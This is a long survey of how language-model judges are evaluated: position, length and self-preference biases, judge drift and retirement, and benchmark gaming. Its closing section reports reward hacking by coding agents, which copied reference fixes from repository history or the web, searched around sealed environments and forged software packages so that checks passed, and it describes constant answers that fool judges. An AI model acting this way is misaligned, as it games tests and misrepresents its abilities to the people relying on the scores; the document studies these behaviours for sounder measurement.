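In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judge models choose between summaries of similar length, written for 200 Guardian science articles, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the prompt placed the article before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary was shown first, in both orders, in 52% of pairs when the article came before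 the summaries, but in only 7% when it came after them.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which was also the most consistent judge when it repeated a grading. This measure can miss order effects that cancel out. In Zarei's study, when the summaries came first, gpt-oss-120b changed its winner in 24% of pairs, but it favoured each position about equally often, so its overall lean was only 0.5 points. A builder should therefore report both the overall lean and the share of pairs in which the winner changes.

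The size of the position bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found a bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second.

A builder who runs both orders can average the results, as JudgeArena does, or record a tie. Zarei's team reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting the judge answer "Equal" and having it analyse both summaries on each criterion before comparing them. But adding "Equal" to a simple request for an overall preference increased disagreement in six of eight settings, partly because judges often answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other.

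With both changes, the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and answered "Equal" both times in 51% to 67%. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show whether the summaries judged equal were equally good.

### Length

Before Zarei's team controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The team then made each model revise its summary until it was close to a tenth of the article's length, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

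A judge model may rightly prefer a longer answer because it is more complete, or it may simply favour length. *Judging the Judges* tests these explanations separately by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. On a scale where zero means no preference, three of its five judges favoured the padded answers by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly disfavoured them (−0.12). These four judges all chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time, so the three that favoured filler also favoured completeness.

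The effect also appears in newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from physicians and rank one another's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher out of eight, after adjusting for which model wrote it. Some of the extra text was probably useful, so this figure may overstate the bias.

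Norman and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, compared with about 0.25 for Zarei's original summaries. A correlation this close to zero is puzzling, because even an unbiased judge should often choose the longer answer when it is more complete. Norman's team used only one prompt and one benchmark for this test and warn against generalising from it. Testing a judge with padded answers is safer than relying on their result.

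### The judge's own outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve. The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer, but a model that writes the best answers should pick them often. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answer. The two rank columns below are calculations from their published figures:

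| Judge | Wins it gave its own answers | Average rank from other judges | Average rank from itself | Self-preference, in places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges already ranked it about second, so its bias of 0.97 places, though below average, was close to the largest possible. Qwen 3.8 27B rarely picked its own answers, but still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

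Comparing scores instead of ranks can hide self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points (out of 5) lower than the other judges did, probably because it was a strict grader in general, but it ranked them above 94% of competing answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the judge's score for its own output minus a trusted "gold" score, so a judge's general strictness or leniency can distort that measure too.

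Ansari's comparison does not rule out another explanation, that a judge may pass its own false answers because it makes the same factual error when answering and judging, rather than because it favours its own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that code can check, such as whether a response contains commas or a program passes a test. They divided the judge's false pass rate on its own outputs by its false pass rate on unrelated models' outputs. If the two rates are 15% and 10%, the ratio is 1.5.

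On programming problems, GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 20. GPT-5 was right on 97% of verdicts overall, so the ratio compares small error rates. A strong model's failures also tend to be on hard problems, where any judge is more likely to make mistakes. When Pombal's team compared problems of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell from 6.0 to between 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, so difficulty may explain much of that model's apparent self-preference.

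Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for the difficulty of each question. They showed a judge its own wrong answer beside a better one and recorded the probability that it chose its own. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers with 54% probability and other models' wrong answers with 34%, a self-preference of 20 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 33% and 38%.

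Across all experiments, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this comparison. The judges were mostly older models, and the larger ones were more likely to show real self-preference. However, a model can still inflate its own score without favouring itself, because it may be a poor judge on the questions it answered wrongly.

These designs rule out different explanations:

| Comparison | Rules out | What could still look like self-preference |
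| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the judge picks its own answer | Nothing | Better answers |
| Judge's score for its own answer and a trusted score | Better answers | General leniency |
| Rank of the same answer from its own judge and from others | Better answers, general leniency | Mistakes or tastes shared by the answer and its judge |
| Judge's errors on its own failures and on unrelated models' failures | Better answers, general leniency | Harder questions |
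| Votes for its own wrong answer and for another model's wrong answer to the same question | All of the above except shared mistakes or tastes | Differences between the two wrong answers |

Self-preference also affects rubrics that code cannot check. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the standard and adjusted for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 still gave itself 4 to 5 points too many out of 100.

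Hiding the models' names helps little when the judge can respond to a familiar style. Ansari's judges did not see names in the main experiment, and revealing them reduced self-preference by 0.09 places. But labels can matter when judges can't recognize a style. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. With labels added, judges raised scores for selections marked as their own and lowered scores for those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them.

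### Outputs from related models

Evidence that judges favour related models is weaker. Ansari's judges ranked answers from their own company's two models 1.27 places higher than other companies' judges did, but one of those two answers was always the judge's own, so the gap may partly reflect self-preference. Pombal and colleagues separated self-preference from family preference, and found family preference on criteria that code can check. On HealthBench, they report that Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models, especially the smallest. But Gemma 27B overrated the smallest by 4.4 points and the unrelated Qwen 30B overrated it by 4.9, so weak answers may simply be easy to overrate.

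A judge may also favour another company's model if that model was trained on the judge's outputs. Pombal's team cites earlier evidence of this, so checking company names may not identify every related judge.

### Strictness and leniency

A judge model can be too lenient and miss real errors, or too strict and penalise correct work. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark from the AI testing company Vals AI, measures both biases. Models grade scans of handwritten university work in mathematics and computer science. Each rubric item is a possible deduction, and the model decides which ones apply. GPT-5 then compares these decisions with an answer key.

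About 87% of the decisions in SAGE concern errors that the student did not make. SAGE originally scored graders by the share of submissions with every decision correct, and a grader that never deducted anything scored 42%. The current version averages the share of real errors the grader caught and the share of other items it correctly left alone. A grader that never deducts now scores 50%, as does one that always deducts. Claude Opus 5.5 led on December 3, 2026, with 91.3%. All of the top ten models missed real errors more often than they deducted for correct work.

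The new rule gives equal weight to the rate of missed errors and the rate of wrong deductions, which favours stricter graders because real errors are rare. Suppose a stricter prompt catches 11 more of every 100 real errors, but also wrongly deducts points in 2 more of every 100 cases with no real error. Its score rises by (11 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4.5 points. But in 1,000 decisions, 130 of them involving real errors, it catches about 14 more errors while adding about 17 wrong deductions.

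Vals AI tried this by adding a sentence that included "do not give the student the benefit of the doubt". Scores moved by up to 4.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 overtook GPT-6.1 Sol. Sonnet caught 11 percentage points more of the real errors. It had previously detected many of the linear algebra errors it let pass, but classed them as typos or minor ambiguities. Kimi K3 barely changed, which suggests that it had not detected the errors it let pass. A prompt can change how severely a judge treats the errors it detects, but may do little to help it detect more.

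Whether a stricter grader is better depends on how it is used. A teacher who reviews every deduction can remove the wrong ones, but will not see errors that a lenient grader missed. If nobody reviews the marks, wrong deductions matter more.

### Wording and layout

SAGE's extra sentence changed the judge's instructions. Changes to the output itself can also affect a verdict. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe a RAND tool that tests judges by making such changes. Dev and colleagues released it in February 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code. It works in four steps:

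1. The user supplies outputs, their correct labels, and the judge's model, prompt and rubric.
2. A language model rewrites the outputs, and a second model can check that each rewrite suits the test. A person can accept, edit or reject it.
3. The judge grades the new versions.
4. The harness reports how often the verdict matches the expected one.

Some rewrites should leave the verdict unchanged: a paraphrase, a longer or shorter version with the same content, or a new layout with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation. Others should reverse it, because the new version breaks a rule that the original followed or the other way round. The harness also grades unchanged copies to test consistency. The RAND team tried GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. These are the average shares of expected verdicts:

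| Test | FORTRESS (security risks) | HarmBench (harmful requests) | PERSUADE (school essays) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Three layout changes | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Reversed label | 50% | 63% | not tested |

The paper concludes that layout changes generally hurt judges' performance more than wording changes do. The HarmBench results fit that conclusion, but the FORTRESS results show the opposite. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score to only 38% of unchanged copies, so the low results for new layouts may have little to do with layout. Most tests used about ten outputs, so one output could change a judge's result by roughly ten points. The results show that a judge can fail these tests, but are too uncertain to rank the four judges or the types of change.

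The harness can also edit records of an agent's work. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed the added violation in five of 16 records, while the other judges missed two each. In 16 records edited to follow the rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported four violations, and the other judges reported one each.

A script can standardise blank lines and spacing before grading, which removes some layout effects. Instructions are harder to standardise. Biskupski and Kleber found that the most effective prompt depended heavily on the judge model, so a builder who changes the judge should test the prompt again.

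### Languages other than English

Norman's team tested judges only in English, and good results in English may not carry over to other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews work on them. In one study it covers, a judge had very low agreement with people on Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. In another, agreement was significantly lower on Bengali and Odia than on other languages.

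The review also describes judges that tended to prefer English responses even when the user had asked for another language. The benchmark's developers adjusted the judge's prompt to counter this. Prompting a judge to check the language of a response does not ensure that it understands that language well, so builders need human labels in each language to test this. The review includes work that used judges in several languages without reporting their reliability.

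### What the remedies leave untouched

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Biases it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping the order | Position | Length, self-preference, strictness, layout, language |
| Controlling for length | Length | Position, self-preference, strictness, layout, language |
| Using a panel of different judges | Biases that differ between judges, including self-preference | Biases that most of the panel shares |
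| Excluding related judges | Self-preference and family preference | Position, length, strictness, layout, language |

Controlling for length can also penalise useful detail. Zarei's method makes the summaries similar in length instead of adjusting their scores, but this works only if the builder can control what the models write. It also does not address position bias, since the reversal rates of 24% to 53% occurred after the lengths had been equalised.

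A panel works best when its judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures both each judge's accuracy and how strongly judges' errors correlate. In Pombal's study, a vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. On RAND's edited agent records, the best panel of three was no more accurate than the best single judge. A panel drawn from SAGE's top ten would probably still be lenient, because all ten tend to be lenient.

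Excluding each model's verdict on itself can change a ranking. Across all eight of Ansari's judges, GPT-5.6 Sol placed ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, with an average rank of 4.30 to Sonnet's 4.39. Without the two models' verdicts on themselves, Sonnet's average is about 4.5 and Sol's about 4.7, which puts Sonnet ahead.

Removing a different judge for each model creates another problem if the panel averages scores instead of ranks. A model whose related judge is strict gains an advantage, because that judge scores only its competitors. Using the same panel for every model, with no judge related to any of them, avoids this.

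## Open and closed judge models, and what happens when the judge changes

A builder can choose a general open-weight model as the judge, an open-weight model trained to judge, or a closed model that runs on a company's servers. General models, open or closed, can follow almost any rubric and output format. A trained judge can be accurate for its size, but it often works only in the formats it learned. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight judge and use it again years later, but the company behind a closed judge can change or withdraw it.

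### How training a judge works

Training starts with outputs that already have correct verdicts, such as pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe the main methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses a teacher model, which writes a critique and a verdict for each pair. The builder keeps the critiques that reach the correct verdict and trains the judge to reproduce them.
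- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** also uses the critiques that reach the wrong verdict. Training makes the judge more likely to write the correct critique than the wrong one.
- **Reinforcement learning** needs no teacher. The judge writes its own critiques, and training rewards it when the verdict is correct.

For *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained a judge to both score single responses and compare pairs. They started with 20,000 instructions, each with five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5. They paired the five in every possible way, which gave 200,000 pairs, and had GPT-4 write a comparison for each. They then trained one copy of the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B to give scores and another to compare pairs, and merged the two by combining their weights. The merged model's scores had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.595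 for a model trained on both tasks together.

On a benchmark with human scores, Prometheus 2's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with people's, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4's. Prometheus 2 correlated more strongly with GPT-4 (0.659) than with people, so it may have learned some of GPT-4's errors along with its skill. It can only give scores from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two answers, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Biskupski and Kleber got unexpected results when they gave it their own prompts, and had to use the one its developers supply.

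Skywork-Critic-70B specialises in comparing pairs of answers. According to SkyworkAI's *Introduction to Skywork Critic Series Models*, the developers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on public preference data, a few hundred human labels and artificial bad answers. To make a bad answer, they either had a model respond to a slightly different question or inserted a subtle error into a good response. In September 2024, Skywork-Critic-70B ranked first among generative models on RewardBench, a test for judges, with a score of 93.3. The Llama model it was built on scored 84.0, and GPT-4o scored 86.7.

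### JudgeArena's comparison

In August 2026, Lushtaku and colleagues compared all three types of judge with human votes from LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. They drew 100 random English instructions for the 20 models with the most votes, which probably means 100 per model and 2,000 comparisons in total. The brackets give 95% intervals, and the cost is for 1,000 verdicts:

| Judge | Type | Cost | Kappa | Rank correlation |
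| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-4-31b-it | Open | $0.25 | 0.17 (0.14–0.20) | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) |
| gemini-3.1-flash | Closed | $0.47 | 0.17 (0.13–0.20) | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
| qwen3.5-122b-a10b | Open | $4.16 | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) |
| qwen3.5-27b | Open | $4.07 | 0.14 (0.11–0.17) | 0.67 (0.28–0.87) |
| deepseek-v3.2 | Open | $0.44 | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | 0.78 (0.47–0.92) |
| qwen3.5-9b | Open | $0.43 | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) |
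| gpt-5.4-nano | Closed | $0.36 | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | 0.75 (0.39–0.91) |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Trained | $0.74 | 0.08 (0.05–0.11) | 0.48 (0.03–0.80) |

The open Gemma model matched the closed Gemini model on kappa (agreement beyond chance) at about half the cost. Both closed judges are small, cheap models, so the test does not show how Gemma compares with the strongest closed ones. The rank correlations are too uncertain to show whether any judge is better than another.

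Skywork-Critic-70B came last, but its base model and training data date from 2024 and its rivals are much newer, so the result doesn't show that training makes a judge worse. It is still a good reason not to pick an old trained judge today.

All the kappas are low, which Lushtaku's team attributes to the difficulty and subjectivity of the task. When the researchers labelled 200 English and French instructions, they got a kappa of 0.2. The paper's text says the judges outperform this figure, but the highest kappa in its table is 0.17. With only 200 instructions, the 0.2 is probably uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the best judges may match the researchers, but these results don't show that they do better.

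The team also used Gemma's verdicts in place of votes to estimate the models' Elo ratings, which express how often one model beats another. The estimates were off by 54 points on average. A model with a 54-point lead wins about 58% of comparisons, so these estimates can separate strong models from weak ones but not close rivals.

The researchers tested three open-weight judges in every other language with at least 100 comparisons, using up to 200 for each. Gemma agreed with voters more closely than Qwen3.5-27B did in most languages. In three languages the interval for kappa included zero, so the judges may have done no better than chance, and JudgeArena excludes those languages by default. The 33 languages it supports only had to beat chance, which is a low bar. The researchers also warn that a high kappa doesn't necessarily mean a language is easy to judge, because its voters may have read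 more carefully or asked easier questions.

Translating the judge's prompt from English into Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese changed eight models' win rates in those languages by at most two percentage points.

### Silent updates and retired judges

A company can update a closed judge without telling its users. Dated version names such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13 reduce this risk, but outsiders cannot inspect the weights to confirm that nothing has changed.

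Companies also retire old models. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of models it is withdrawing, included the judges behind several well-known graders as of early August 2026:

| Grader | Original judge | Listed shutdown date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 in one entry, 23 October 2026 in another |
| MT-Bench | gpt-4 | 23 October 2026 |
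| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| PaperBench | o3-mini | 23 October 2026 |
| ProofGrader | o3 | 11 December 2026 |

In a footnote, Lushtaku and colleagues name GPT-4o as the judge for AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and m-Arena-Hard (Arena-Hard translated into other languages), but their table of the original judges lists it only for m-Arena-Hard. According to the retirement notice they cite (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left it available to developers at that time.

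OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires most models, but only weeks for some previews. It has also scheduled the closure of its Evals platform, where developers could build and run graders, for 30 November 2026.

When a judge model is no longer available, its published scores remain, but nobody can use it to grade new systems. A new system's score from a different judge is comparable with the old scores only if someone regrades the old outputs with that judge.

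### How much scores move when the judge changes

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured what happens when a builder replaces a judge with its successor. They used a fixed set of 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Three pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer version from the same family, scored them with the same prompt. The table gives the results for the main pool of proposals, with shifts in standard deviations:

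| Change of judge | Average shift | Proposals replaced in the top 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of this turnover is random, because the judges ran at a temperature above zero and would change some scores if the same version were rerun. Switching to the new version added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral on top of this random turnover.

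The average shift in scores is a poor guide to how much a new version of a judge harms the grading. Gemma's average shift was close to zero because its new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. Mistral's new version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals. It still wrote a specific critique of each one, and its lists of defects still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones, so a builder who read only the critiques would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model scored code reviews without this problem.

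Changing the judge model can make grading stricter or more lenient. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, while DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model by 0.42. When Zhang and Yang gave the older and newer judges the same facts about each proposal, the gap between them barely changed, so it is not simply a difference in knowledge.

A formula that converts old scores into new ones can correct an average but not individual scores. For Qwen and Gemma, the best linear conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how much each proposal's score changed.

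A new judge is not always more accurate than the one it replaces. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested judges against labelled answers on four datasets. Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B raised accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 62%. But none of nine comparisons between successive releases of MiniMax, a closed judge in this study, found a significant difference. A builder who changes judges may therefore lose comparability with old scores without a measurable gain in accuracy.

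A new judge can also change which system comes first. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants anticipate users' needs, regraded the same responses to 50 conversations with three judges. GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first when the judge was Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6. This pattern is consistent with GPT-5.4 favoring a related model, but without human labels we can't tell which judge was right. GPT-5.5 came first in one category with all three judges, so that result is safer to rely on than the overall ranking.

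### Drift without a new judge

Scores can also drift when the software around the grader changes. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that on 12 February 2026 it made a major upgrade to the tools, software environment and token limits it gives each model in its tests. Scores rose significantly, although neither the tasks nor the models had changed. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its infrastructure, for example because their tests need network access. Leaving them out could in theory move a score by up to 3.2 percentage points, but the effect is probably much smaller, since models had already solved 11 of the 16 elsewhere.

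Even the rule for handling unreadable replies can affect measured accuracy. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, letting two judges debate seemed to raise accuracy by up to 31.7 percentage points. But the software counted an unreadable reply in the first round as a vote for answer A, and the researchers did not record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

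Human standards can change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their idea of what the criteria should be. Someone who at first accepts answers without sources may start rejecting them after finding a few invented facts. The early and late labels then follow different rules, and a judge that matches one set will disagree with the other. Labellers can fix this by relabelling the early outputs once the criteria have settled.

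Finally, the outputs can change while the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge may stop agreeing with people because users start asking for different things or the application's policies change.

Singh and colleagues tested whether trained judges stay accurate when the models they grade improve. They trained judges on mathematics answers from older models that were right 17–26% of the time, then tested them on answers from models that were right 42–50% of the time. Across all nine combinations of base model and training method they tried, the judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers.

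That drop might have occurred even with up-to-date judges, because a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. To check, the researchers trained new judges on the stronger models' answers and tested them on the same material. The new judges were always more accurate than the old ones, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated training data explains at least part of the drop. They also graded the older answers about as well as the old judges did, and sometimes better. But almost all the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, so new questions can reduce accuracy even when the answers come from familiar models.

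### Remedies and their limits

Storing an open-weight judge protects a builder from silent updates to the model and from its retirement. The judge's results may still differ slightly between runs, because GPU calculations can vary even with the same software and settings. Using a hosting service, as Lushtaku's team did for Gemma, gives the host partial control over the software and settings, although anyone can still download the weights and check. A judge that never changes may also become less suitable every year as it grades newer outputs.

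**Regrading a fixed set of outputs.** The builder stores some human-labelled outputs, often called anchors, and has the judge grade them again at intervals and after every known change. Suppose a chatbot's average score falls from 80 to 74. If the anchors' average score has also fallen by six points, the judge has probably changed. If the anchor scores have stayed the same, the chatbot or its users' requests have probably changed.

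Before replacing a judge, Zhang and Yang recommend grading a varied set of anchors with both versions, which takes about 200 calls in their design. They check for three problems in order:

1. If more than half the anchors get the same score, or the new judge barely separates good outputs from bad ones, do not use it.
2. If the order has changed more than it does when the same judge runs twice, regrade the old outputs or keep the old judge.
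3. If only the average has moved, adjust the scores.

The researchers set the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data. A small set of anchors can also make a shift look larger or smaller than it is. For Gemma, the shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on the main pool. For GPT-5.5, it was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the main pool.

Many teams that monitor continuously rerun a significance test each time a new result arrives, and every test is another chance to cross the 5% threshold by luck. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed. Li's method accumulates evidence in a way that limits the total chance of a false alarm, however often a team checks. It tracks the product's scores and the anchors separately, and attributes the change to the judge if the anchors set off an alarm before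 the product's scores do or soon afterwards.

Li tested the method by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 trials, and in 110 of 120 trials when Li instead made the judge's prompt stricter. But if the judge and the product change at about the same time, the method attributes the change only to the judge and can miss a real decline in the product.

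Another weakness of anchors is that they are old outputs, so a judge can keep grading them perfectly while failing on new kinds of answers. The builder therefore needs to label some recent outputs too, and keep the original anchors so that results stay comparable over time. The original anchors are also useful when someone edits the judge's prompt, since fixing known mistakes can introduce errors on cases the judge used to handle well, as *PromptOps* notes.

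Epoch AI keeps a log of numbered, dated versions of its SWE-bench Verified setup, describing what changed in each and whether it expects scores to move. Its default graph shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, so readers do not mistake the February upgrade for progress by the models. In three later entries, Epoch AI predicts no effect on existing scores, which only a rerun can confirm. A log also cannot include a change that a judge's owner never announced.

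If only the judge has changed, the builder can regrade stored outputs, paying only for the new judge's calls. If the tools or time limits have changed, the old systems have to do the tasks again. This is expensive, and Epoch AI reran only what it calls key models after its upgrade. It is also impossible once a company has retired the system. A builder who expects to change judges should grade a large batch with both judges while the old one is still available.

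## Gaming: outputs that earn credit they do not deserve

A model can earn undeserved credit by exploiting a weakness in the grader, finding and copying the reference solution, or reproducing the solution from its training data. Only the first is strictly a fault of the grading rule. A copied or memorized solution still works, so even a perfect grader would pass it. The score is misleading because readers take it as evidence that the model can solve new problems.

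| | What the model submits | What needs fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting the grader | A bad output that passes | The grading rule, or the software that applies it |
| Finding the solution | A correct output, copied | The environment the agent works in |
| Memorising the benchmark | A correct output, recalled | The tasks, which were public before training |

Researchers often use "reward hacking" for both exploiting the grader and copying an answer. For example, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists four types of reward hacking in coding tasks. One is tampering with the grading software, and the other three are ways of finding an existing fix to copy.

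### Constant and near-empty answers

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every question. It achieved top-ranked results, with an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval figure included a correction for length, which did not stop the exploit.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that near-empty answers could also pass. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes this to judges solving the question themselves instead of checking the answer. Larger models do this more, so a more capable judge can be easier to fool. A model trained against such a judge can discover the weakness on its own and end up writing almost nothing. The 2025 paper's remedy was to train judges, called Master-RMs, that resist these answers and still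 grade ordinary ones accurately.

These results are too old to show how often current judges make the same mistakes. A builder can test a particular judge with little effort by having it grade some answers that are empty, off-topic or identical for every question.

### Copied fixes in SWE-Bench Pro

Like SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro uses problems that developers have already fixed. Its original environments included each project's full version history, so an agent could find the developers' fix there. An agent with internet access could also look for the fix on GitHub, where the projects publish their code.

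Datacurve, the maker of DeepSWE, used a language model to review about 90 runs per model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took the fix from the history in more than 12% of their runs. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The rate was about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a test of a newer model with web access, in which copying was much more common. Cursor, a company with its own coding model, had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Opus 4.8 without being told which had passed. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the history in 9%. It used a retrieved fix in 63% of its passing runs. After Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell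 from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

The share of passes that were copied suggests far more score inflation than copying caused. Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell only 14 points in the sealed environment, where it could not retrieve fixes. It could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without copying. Counting every copied pass as a failure would give it 32%, less than half its sealed score.

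*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the benchmark, reports a similar proportion. A frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) without access to GitHub. The model's ability to pass most of these tasks without copying may also explain why Opus 4.6 copied solutions for a quarter of the tasks it passed in Datacurve's sample, yet its score barely fell in Cursor's sealed test. The prompts may have differed too, and Jain notes that copying increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

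### Sealing the environment

Most operators responded by blocking the agent's access to the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history after the original issue and allows no network access. The Center for AI Safety hides the history and blocks GitHub, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that more powerful models may find other routes to the answer.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that a model the AI company Poolside was training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend because it had learned to search the repository's history. Removing the history did not end the problem, because agents also searched GitHub and, when they could not reach it, web archives and package registries. Poolside could not simply disconnect the agents from the internet, because some benchmark tasks need it.

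SWE-Bench Pro V2 lets the agent contact only the server that runs its model. With the network open, 32 of 642 Opus 5 runs contacted sites that host code. With it closed, some agents that could not download a software package forged one, and the forgeries earned passes when the grader ran in the agent's own container. Dan and colleagues therefore grade the agent's patch in a clean container, as DeepSWE does. All the forgeries they report failed there.

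Agents still look for the answer when the environment is sealed to keep them from finding it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects in such an environment. Nearly every model searched for an answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui had chosen tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the result does not show how common it is in ordinary work.

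Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied fixes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. With that change, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists neither benchmark in version 2.1 of the index.

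### Memorised benchmarks

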